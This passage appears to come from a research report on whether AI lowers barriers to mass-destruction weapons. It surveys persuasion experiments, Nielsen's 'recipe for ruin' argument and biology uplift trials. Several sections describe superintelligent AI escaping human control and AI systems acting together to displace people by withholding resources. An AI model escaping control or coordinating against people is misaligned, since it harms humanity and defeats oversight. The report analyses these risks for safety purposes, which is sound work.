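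Governments have not agreed on a ban on autonomous weapons. A UN review conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, with a two-year mandate to develop an international instrument, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross as regretting the outcome, which came a month after 163 states had called for negotiations.

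### Mass persuasion

A persuasion campaign needs no explosives or laboratory. The best evidence on how well AI persuades comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

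AI moved opinions further than every group of humans it was compared with. It beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 4.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by about 7 pence.

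The experiments also come close to running the substitution test. The researchers coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points, but its lead fell to zero when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. Normally it answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it writes.

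Money can buy volume, at least in part. At the £140 an hour that the canvassers received, a million ten-minute conversations would cost about £23 million, which a national campaign could afford but a lone extremist could not. Hired workers would persuade somewhat fewer people per conversation than AI, but they would be doing the same kind of thing. Persuasion therefore looks like an old activity that AI makes much cheaper, even though there is no separate weapon to take away.

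The effects also fall far short of devastation. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a persuader still has to reach people, and that it is hard to get fifteen minutes of someone's attention without paying them. But people may talk to AI systems many times, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

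Changing a view on British policy is also very different from making someone willing to kill. If persuasion contributed to devastation, it would probably be by raising *w*, the fraction of people willing to use some other weapon. As an invented example, suppose a campaign reaches 100 million people and turns one in 100,000 of them into a willing mass murderer. That would add 1,000 people to a residual of 8,000. By Bostrom's reasoning about weapons of unknown power, an increase of one eighth hardly matters. Persuading one of the few people who control nuclear weapons would matter much more, but experiments with paid strangers are poor evidence about that.

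### Superintelligence as a recipe for ruin

The view that AI is itself the weapon is most plausible for systems much more capable than any in these experiments. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a simple, cheap and easily made technology that would end humanity. He mainly fears that artificial superintelligence, a system that can quickly learn to outperform intelligent people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would find such recipes. But he also considers that it might escape human control and destroy humanity because doing so is convenient for its goals, much as people have wiped out other species. In that case, he writes, superintelligence "itself is a kind of recipe for ruin".

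This idea needs three more premises to support the weapon reading. The system must be able to get whatever means it needs once it is running, so that the person who starts it needs no weapon. Copies must become cheap enough for many people to run. And at least one of those people must be malicious or careless, which is very likely if there are millions of them. Sotos would dispute the premise about means, because he thinks an intelligence can do harm only through peripheral systems. But people are connecting AI systems to such peripherals, and a system that is very good at persuasion or hacking could make some of the connections itself.

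Another reply to Nielsen is that the danger is real but has little to do with recipes for mass destruction. Suppose that companies gradually put AI systems in charge of robots, power stations and food distribution, using ordinary technology no more destructive than a warehouse robot. If the systems then acted together, they could displace people by withholding what people need to live.

The reply supports the view that AI is the weapon in one way, because the harm no longer depends on anyone inventing or building a special weapon. But it also makes superintelligence a poor fit for a Type-1 vulnerability. A recipe for ruin is dangerous because it takes so few resources, whereas putting robots and control systems throughout the world's infrastructure takes years of investment by thousands of organizations. A vandal couldn't supply these systems but could exploit them once they were in place,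 so the ease of destruction would depend on what others had already built.

Nielsen treats vulnerability as a spectrum, which leaves room for both cases. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. Now, he thinks, bioengineering plausibly lets much smaller actors cause world-changing destruction. A superintelligence that only a few states could afford to run would resemble the position in 1960, while one that anybody could copy would leave the world more vulnerable than it has ever been.

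### Weapons that people wield and systems that nobody controls

Discussions of AI as a weapon often fail to distinguish a weapon, which does at least roughly what its user wants, from a system that escapes control and may act against everyone's wishes, including those of the people who started it. The two cases need different calculations.

For a weapon, *w* is the tiny fraction of people who want mass destruction. For a system that might escape, it is the fraction willing to run the system for ordinary reasons such as profit or research, which could include nearly everyone with access. The risk then depends on how likely each system is to stay under control. As an invented example, if ten companies each run such a system with a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of it, the chance of at least one escape is almost 10 percent a year. The companies in this example are not malicious,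 and ten is too few to count as "many actors". In Bostrom's scheme this looks more like Type 0, where people devastate civilization by accident, or like Type 2a if the companies or their governments are racing one another.

The vandal falls in between. He wants destruction and chooses to start the agent, but he may be unable to control what it does next. The same is true of someone who releases a contagious pathogen, which people readily call a weapon. The agent is his weapon because he released it to do harm. A careless researcher who started the same agent by mistake could cause identical damage, but a smaller apocalyptic residual would not prevent it.

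*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between two of the 24 risks that 272 experts assessed over three rounds in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI as a tool, for instance to write malware, design biological weapons or deploy autonomous ones. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and cyber-offense that could cause mass harm through misuse, an AI system with the wrong goals, or an accident.

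The experts gave the two categories almost the same chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if efforts to reduce the risks did not increase: 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities. With practical and cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to about 12 percent. These figures are not evidence for either reading of AI's role, because the weapons category combines help with biological weapons, where AI lowers the barrier, with malware that does its damage directly. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the two categories overlap, and that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. The survey counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation requires 1,200 times as many deaths, so the percentages are not estimates of that outcome.

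### Every weapon has parts

One objection to distinguishing AI as an aid from AI as the weapon is that every weapon depends on other technologies. A nuclear bomb combines fissile metal, conventional explosives and electronics, and it needs an aircraft or missile to carry it. A drone swarm combines drones, software and guns. Even the vandal's agent needs computers, networks and flaws in other people's software. If AI counts only as an aid whenever it works through something else, then by the same standard no technology is ever the weapon itself.

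Part of the answer is that attackers bring some of these technologies, while the rest are already in place. An arsonist relies on the timber in a house, but the timber is not his weapon. Similarly, a hospital's dependence on its computers is a feature of the target, not part of the weapon. This is why the removal test excludes existing infrastructure.

The rest of the objection is correct. The readings differ in degree, according to how much work and how many scarce materials are still needed to cause harm once the AI is running. After a chatbot gives advice, the attackers still have to acquire materials, make the weapon and deliver it. Swarm software can't hurt anyone without thousands of armed drones. The vandal has nothing left to do once the AI agent is running.

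A case can also move along this scale as AI systems do more of the work. If an AI system could place orders, hire contractors and run an automated laboratory, a person who wanted a pathogen would have much less to do than one who only got advice. The case would then look more like the vandal's, even though the pathogen was the same. It would still differ from the vandal's because the AI system would need physical materials, and a supplier could refuse its order just as it could refuse a person's.

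## AI that discovers new means of destruction

AI systems that do research may discover destructive technologies that nobody knew of, a possibility that both the threshold-lowering reading and the weapon reading leave out. In Bostrom's image, people would then draw balls from the urn faster. In the formula for expected harm, each discovery adds a technology to the list, and nobody can estimate that technology's *N*, *w*, *s* or *h* in advance.

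### Wider access and a higher ceiling

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes between AI that gives more people a known biological capability and AI that extends what the most capable people can do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mainly lower barriers. Sandbrink expects them to get better at helping non-experts with laboratory work as developers turn them into lab assistants and autonomous science tools. Biological design tools are models trained on biological data, such as protein or gene sequences, that help scientists design molecules with chosen properties. They mainly raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst that anyone could do, and are less helpful to beginners, who have little use for a design they can't build.

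Sandbrink warns that language models and design tools could together increase the maximum harm an agent can cause and make the more harmful agents broadly accessible. Suppose, for example, that a design tool leads to a terrible new agent that only 100 specialists can make. If one person in a million is willing to use it, the chance that any of the 100 is willing is only 1 in 10,000. If language models then enable ten million people to make the agent, about ten of them will be willing to use it.

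Scientists already have many design tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The count includes tools of every kind, so it measures activity rather than danger. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which mutations would help the virus escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. Predictions of immune escape help vaccine designers prepare, but they could also help someone who wanted to make a more dangerous virus.

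### The recipes-for-ruin argument

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, generalized this point from biology to the whole of science. He developed the argument in *ASI existential risk* (2025) and again in *Which Future?*. It has four premises:

1. Deep understanding of nature gives people more power to do harm as well as good.
2. Recipes for ruin may exist, even though nobody has found one yet.
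3. AI that speeds up science would find such recipes sooner, and might find some that people never would have.
4. Defense against new threats often moves at the speed of institutions, so discovery could outrun it.

Nielsen concludes that superintelligent AI would be dangerous even if it always did what its users wanted. He acknowledges that his version of the vulnerable world hypothesis is more extreme than Bostrom's, which doesn't require the destructive technology to be cheap.

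His standard example of understanding that can be used for both good and harm is quantum mechanics, which contributed to semiconductors and modern medicine but also to nuclear weapons. In biology, he gives the more specific reason that someone who designs a virus to deliver gene therapy has to control how it evades the immune system and how often it causes lethal side effects, and a person who has learned to reduce such a property can often increase it.

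Nielsen admits that the dial is only a rule of thumb and does not fit nuclear weapons well, because a chain reaction is an abrupt change rather than a change of degree. He falls back on the claim that fundamental knowledge comes before all its applications, good and bad, and that only experience can show which predominate. This claim is hard to dispute but weak, because the harmful uses of a discovery may be much harder to achieve than the helpful ones. Billions of people carry semiconductors, for example, while nine states have nuclear weapons. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether there are recipes for mass destruction that are cheap to carry out.

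### Vulnerable and friendly worlds

One of Nielsen's candidates for a recipe is mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be an ordinary bacterium with all of these molecules reversed. Some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognize it, so it could spread unchecked and drive many species to extinction. In 2024, several scientists who had been working toward parts of mirror life out of curiosity publicly gave up that work and published a warning.

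Mirror bacteria are good evidence that well-meaning research can lead toward a catastrophe. They are weaker evidence that it can produce easy recipes for one, since nobody has yet made a mirror bacterium. The case also shows that scientists sometimes notice a danger early and stop.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) uses an imaginary planet to show that a recipe for mass destruction could exist without anyone suspecting it. The planet has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each kept stable by a thin layer of magnesium oxide. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary ones. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use its oxygen, so someone with a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that spread from grain to grain and consumed everything in its path. The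 idea would seem absurd until the inhabitants knew a great deal of chemistry, after which starting the fire would be trivial. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

The planet example counters the view that the laws of physics rule out easy destruction on a huge scale, but it doesn't show whether such destruction is possible on Earth. Nielsen's closest example for Earth is ordinary fire, which one person can start for free. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire. Harm is therefore not always proportional to effort, though fire also suggests that a rich society can live with a danger that is easy to create if it has had centuries to build defenses.

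Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely to ever reach capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition. Nielsen deliberately does not define it as the negation of the vulnerable world hypothesis, and he sees a continuum of positions between the two. He implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life.

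One argument for a friendly world is that any easy catastrophe would already have happened by chance over billions of years. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, a crystal called ice-nine freezes all the water it touches. If such a crystal were easy to form, the argument goes, it would have formed long ago and nobody would be here. Nielsen replies that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that almost none of the arrangements have occurred by chance. People who understood water well could go straight to the dangerous arrangements.

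The reply works for anything that takes deliberate design, but the argument from chance still applies to dangers that nature produces often. Natural pathogens, for instance, have infected people countless times without wiping out humanity. But evolution favors pathogens that spread rather than ones that kill everyone, so this record offers only modest reassurance about viruses designed to kill.

Humanity's survival so far is also weak evidence against a vulnerable world, because people in such a world would have the same record until they found a recipe for ruin. Expert opinion may not help much either. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and called himself an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen observes that people's views on recipes for ruin depend heavily on their training, and that the hypothesis can't be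 tested in the usual way. Even finding a recipe would not prove that its discovery had been nearly inevitable.

In *Which Future?* he nevertheless calls it "very likely" that superintelligence would find such recipes. His examples don't support that much confidence. They show that cheap recipes are possible and that people might not foresee them, which is reason to take the risk seriously but not enough to estimate its probability.

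### Faster discovery and faster defense

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in detail that AI could greatly speed up science. They estimate that making a century of technological progress in ten years would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year once it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In their model, this produces more than 300 years of progress. They acknowledge that the model leaves out the need for equipment and slow experiments, but still think a century of progress in a decade is likely.

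The new dangers they list include engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, far larger nuclear arsenals, and machines that build objects with atomic precision. Only some of these would be available to small groups. An arsenal many times larger than today's would need an enormous industrial base, so it belongs in Bostrom's Type 2a, where states do the damage. Atomically precise manufacturing comes closest to a recipe for ruin, because a machine that can make almost anything could also make weapons, but nobody knows how to build such a machine.

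Faster progress alone would not make a recipe more likely to turn up eventually. Suppose each year of progress at today's pace has a 0.1 percent chance of producing one. A century's worth of that progress then has a 9.5 percent chance, whether it takes a hundred years or ten. AI would increase the total chance only if it explored technologies that people would otherwise never reach. That is plausible, since Nielsen thinks most possible technologies will never be invented.

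More importantly, speed leaves less time to prepare. Nielsen thinks the best objection to his argument is that defenses develop alongside dangers, as when governments responded to the ozone hole with the Montreal Protocol, and that AI would help with defense too. Whether defenses can keep up depends on how much of the defensive work is research.

Suppose the first warning comes 20 years before the recipe, and a defense takes ten years, seven for research and three for approval, manufacture and installation. At today's pace, the defense is ready with ten years to spare. If AI makes all research ten times faster, the recipe arrives two years after the warning. The defensive research takes about eight months, but approval, manufacture and installation still take three years, so the defense comes almost two years too late.

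Institutions do have delays of this kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the US regulator held a key meeting on approving the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the final trial results, possibly because it has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings. They also imagine the Cuban missile crisis at ten times the speed, which would have made it last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

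The calculation assumes, however, that defenders wait for a warning about one particular threat. Some defenses work against many threats and can be in place before anyone discovers the weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, stockpiles of protective equipment and networks that detect new pathogens. Nielsen points out, half-jokingly, that high-containment laboratory space costs at most a few times as much as San Francisco real estate, which suggests that rich countries could protect many buildings if they had to. Defense against biological weapons may therefore be able to keep up with faster discovery, provided that manufacture and installation, which are slow, start early. Such preparation helps less against an unknown kind of danger, because nobody can know what equipment to stockpile.

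### What AI has discovered so far

The most extensive claims of discovery by AI come from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of intensive computing in ChatGPT Pro. About 42 percent of the main results have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised another fourteen.

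Mathematicians have not confirmed most of these results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed them. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says he would treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one go as unverified until others can use the model and reproduce the results.

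Anthropic's claim is more closely related to weapons because it concerns biology. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a system that the company's Claude model found with only "high-level direction" from scientists. (CRISPR is the bacterial system behind today's main gene-editing tools.) The company's biologists asked Claude for interesting new examples of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 examples, which they narrowed to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual version of the enzyme. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

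Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding. He also says his team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If Claude's result depended on that research, it would be an example of AI passing on knowledge rather than extending it. Even if it did not, the agents found a pattern in existing data, and people still have to do the experiments that would explain it.

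In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-1 is the threshold for known ones). If so, Mythos 5 could make capable attackers more dangerous without yet increasing the maximum harm possible. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and a model below the threshold may still be able to do part of the work of creating a novel weapon.

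If the mathematical results hold up, they will show that AI can find things that specialists looked for and missed, at low cost and in many fields at once. That would remove one reason to doubt that AI could discover weapons, namely the belief that it can only recombine what people have already written. The results would not show that AI can find things nobody has thought to look for, because people chose the 4,000 problems.

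Mathematics is also much easier to check than laboratory work. The model produced publishable results on roughly one problem in eleven, if each family of results counts as one problem. At that rate, someone developing a weapon could spend years on failed experiments for each success. Errors in weapons work are also harder to find. The outstanding scientists who designed Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, learned only from its 1954 test that they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. The mistake raised the yield from the expected 6 megatons to 15.

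There is almost no gap between mathematics and weapons in code-breaking, because a new mathematical method could itself be the means of attack. The gap may also narrow in synthetic biology and biochemistry, where MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations to replace some experiments. If AI designs for harmless products, such as new enzymes or medicines, regularly worked the first time someone made them, that would therefore be better evidence that AI could design new biological weapons.

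A recipe for ruin might still take years of experiments to find but almost no experimentation to use. A well-funded laboratory with good intentions could find one, and anyone who read its results could then use it. Even a hint might be enough for others to work out the recipe. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, once told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. After McPhee published the remark, at least two people worked out plausible designs of their own, though neither had the material to build one.

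## Evidence from biology and chemistry

According to the threshold-lowering reading, AI enables some people to carry out dangerous tasks that they could not have managed with a search engine and a library. Researchers can test this claim, and in biology and chemistry their tests range from exam questions to two months of laboratory work. Exam-question tests cost little to run, so there are many of them, and they give the most alarming results. Tests that come closer to making something are rarer, and AI's effect in them has been smaller or less certain.

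### Knowledge tests

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions, which focus on practical laboratory work. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, says that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of experts on questions from their own specialties. Anthropic reports that within a year its Claude models went from scoring below world-class experts on this test to scoring comfortably above them.

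The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes the same trend on the institute's own questions. On troubleshooting questions, the best models scored almost 90 percent higher than human experts, who got 44 percent. In mid-2025, models first outperformed experts on questions that include photographs, such as those a beginner might take of a failed experiment.

These scores measure how well a model answers questions written by experts. A beginner has to think of the questions and notice when an answer is wrong, so Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets, all solvable on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval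 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices' answers left out some of what the models could provide. Safeguards were not the main reason, since about 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

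### Planning exercises

A plan for a whole project is harder to produce than an answer to a single question, and easier to compare with what an attacker would need. Early exercises of this kind provided only weak evidence. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) describe one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots took less than an hour to give undergraduates a list of possible pandemic pathogens and general directions for obtaining them. The exercise had no control group, so nobody knows how far the students would have got with a search engine. The RAND Corporation compared 15 teams planning a biological attack, some with AI models from summer 2023 and some without, and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were.

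The UK institute had a clearer result when it asked non-experts to write one part of a plan, a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) for recovering a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds exaggerate the difference when success is common. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54 percent of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate.

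The largest exercise, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), tested an unreleased model for Amazon on planning whole attacks. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The researchers recruited 527 people with little relevant training and had each of them plan an imaginary attack. In biology, for instance, participants had passed at least one college course but had not finished a degree in the field. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, the attacker was a lone man with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties.

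One group used only a search engine, another used the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones.

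Only the radiological plans met this standard, and they no longer did after Amazon retrained the model and added filters. There was no material uplift in biology or chemistry, although the chemical plans came close on the operational side, which covers practical matters such as avoiding the police. Researchers have paid less attention to that side, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that it is less well understood than the laboratory work.

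Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 69 percent of the chemical cases, against 19 percent of the biological ones. Yet the chemical plans made with the model were not materially better than those made with a search engine, which shows that good teaching is not the same as uplift. One plausible explanation is that the internet already covers the relevant chemistry well enough for a patient beginner.

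The standard is strict in one respect, because a model that helped beginners to write a first plan but couldn't improve an existing one would fail it. The exercise also told participants which agent and target to use, so it didn't test whether AI could help them choose an approach. That is one of the likelier ways for AI to help, and a candid adviser might have saved Aum Shinrikyo years at that stage. The scores are experts' guesses about plans that nobody carried out. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is 12 million times higher than 100 casualties, and the experts put the AI-assisted plans' average chance of reaching even 100 at about 11 percent in chemistry and 3 percent in biology.

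### A trial at the laboratory bench

Only one large randomized trial has tested whether AI helps beginners with the physical work. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, or were short. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques. They randomly assigned participants to use AI or only the internet, and the graders did not know who was in which group.

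The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters.

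Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain the difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The gap in success rates was statistically significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison leaves out everyone who gave up. People with AI also got further through the tasks they didn't finish, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

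After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from reducing a beginner's chances by about a quarter to more than doubling them. Under the model, there is an 85.5 percent probability that the effect is positive. This result is better treated as suggestive than as confirmed, because the researchers chose the analysis after they had seen the completion rates.

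The trial therefore neither shows a meaningful effect nor rules one out. Only nine people completed the core sequence, and two more finishers in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An effect at the upper end of the interval, a 2.6-fold gain, might be serious. If AI gave that gain on each of three independent steps, the whole project would be 18 times as likely to succeed. But the statistical model's estimate for the core sequence was a gain of only 1.32 times, with an upper limit of 2.35, which suggests that gains on separate steps do not simply multiply.

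The trial does provide evidence against very large effects from the models of that time. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predictions) to predict the results. On average, the respondents expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish. A coauthor of the trial reports in METR's account that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

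Zhang and colleagues' experiment used models from about the same months, so much of the gap between roughly fourfold and 1.4-fold gains probably comes from the difference between computer work and lab work. In the DNA task, the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials. People with AI ordered their materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. About 40 percent of them never uploaded a picture, and heavier users did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

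The UK institute is more optimistic about AI's usefulness. It says novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The institute gives no figures and mentions no comparison group for these studies, so they do not measure uplift. Success could also have led to heavier use, since someone whose experiment is going well has more steps to ask about.

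None of this measures what 2026 models can do. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. Better models would make fewer errors, and people are getting more practice at using them, which suggests that a repeat would find a larger effect, though not how much larger. Nobody appears to have published one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still cites this trial for its evidence on novices doing lab work. METR's account recommends a new trial about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of a leading biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year.

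The trial's other limitation is that participants, unlike real attackers, did not have to find their own premises, equipment and materials. They also did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The 5 to 7 percent who finished therefore cannot be used to estimate how many beginners could make a dangerous virus on their own, with or without AI.

### The case from tacit knowledge

Some scholars of biological weapons think the debate overrates information. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, points out that people also expected every new biotechnology since the 1980s, including DNA synthesis and gene editing, to replace skill. But past weapons programs mostly struggled with problems other than access to technology.

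Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at one institute designed it and sent samples and extensive instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not produce it until some of the designers came to work beside them. Even then, they needed three more years to adapt the process to local conditions, and the final weapon differed from the original. The work took five years in all, although these were professionals with the full support of a state.

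Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains this by distinguishing several kinds of tacit knowledge. Individuals have skills they may not know they have, which others learn only by working beside them for a long time. Teams have knowledge that no single member has, and it tends to be lost when the team breaks up. The way an organization runs its work can also help people learn or stop them from learning, and secret programs are bad at helping them learn because they have to hide. No human or AI adviser could pass on all of this as a list of tips.

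She also objects that most assessments stop too early. To turn a biological agent into a weapon, people have to produce enough of it, keep it stable and find a way to spread it. Each stage takes different skills and can ruin the work of earlier stages. The American and Soviet programs both had contamination problems that they sometimes could not overcome.

Lentzos and colleagues add that biological weapons consist of living things, which evolve and react unpredictably to handling, so developing them takes a long period of trial and error. They see the skill needed to handle pathogens as a greater barrier than obtaining them. They argue that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if such weapons were easy to develop. They also thought that people with above-average search skills could already find most or all of what chatbots offered, and cited a 2023 British assessment that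 put AI at the level of an extremely junior analyst. Later results on virology questions and on novices' accuracy have made this part of their case much less convincing.

The usual reply is that models can now do more than repeat what is written down. Unlike a written protocol, a model can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what to change, much as a colleague would. Götting suspects that people call some knowledge tacit because it consists of too many scattered facts to keep in mind without years of experience. A model can hold them all, which would explain why o3 did so well on questions meant to test hands-on knowledge.

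Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that beginners can't tell good troubleshooting advice from bad, and that even perfect instructions can't teach manual skill. Experts, she says, can judge the advice but still have to test it in the laboratory. The bench trial partly supports her, since the models' mistakes in the DNA task are the kind that a beginner misses, and very few people completed all three core tasks.

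But the same trial counts against a strong version of her view. Hong and colleagues had expected cell growing to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. This suggests that people can learn at least some skills that seem to require an apprenticeship without one. AI deserves little credit for this, since the participants found videos more useful, but the result makes it less safe to rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier in general.

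The Soviet example is also an imperfect guide to the worst cases. Staff at Stepnogorsk were trying to mass-produce a weapon for an army. Bostrom's "bio-doom" agent spreads by itself from a single release, so its makers might not need an industrial process, although they would still need an agent far worse than anything the Soviet factory made. Past programs also had no adviser who was available at every hour and could respond to each failure. History is good evidence that practical skill has been a serious barrier, but it can't show how much such coaching would lower that barrier. If AI coaching did overcome it, AI would matter more than any earlier technology that people wrongly expected to replace skill.

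### Precautions, judgments and measurements

According to METR, AI companies usually release a model a few days or weeks after training ends, so they have to decide how to release it long before anyone could finish an eight-week trial with it. Many of their statements about biological risk are therefore precautions, and it is a mistake to cite them as trial results.

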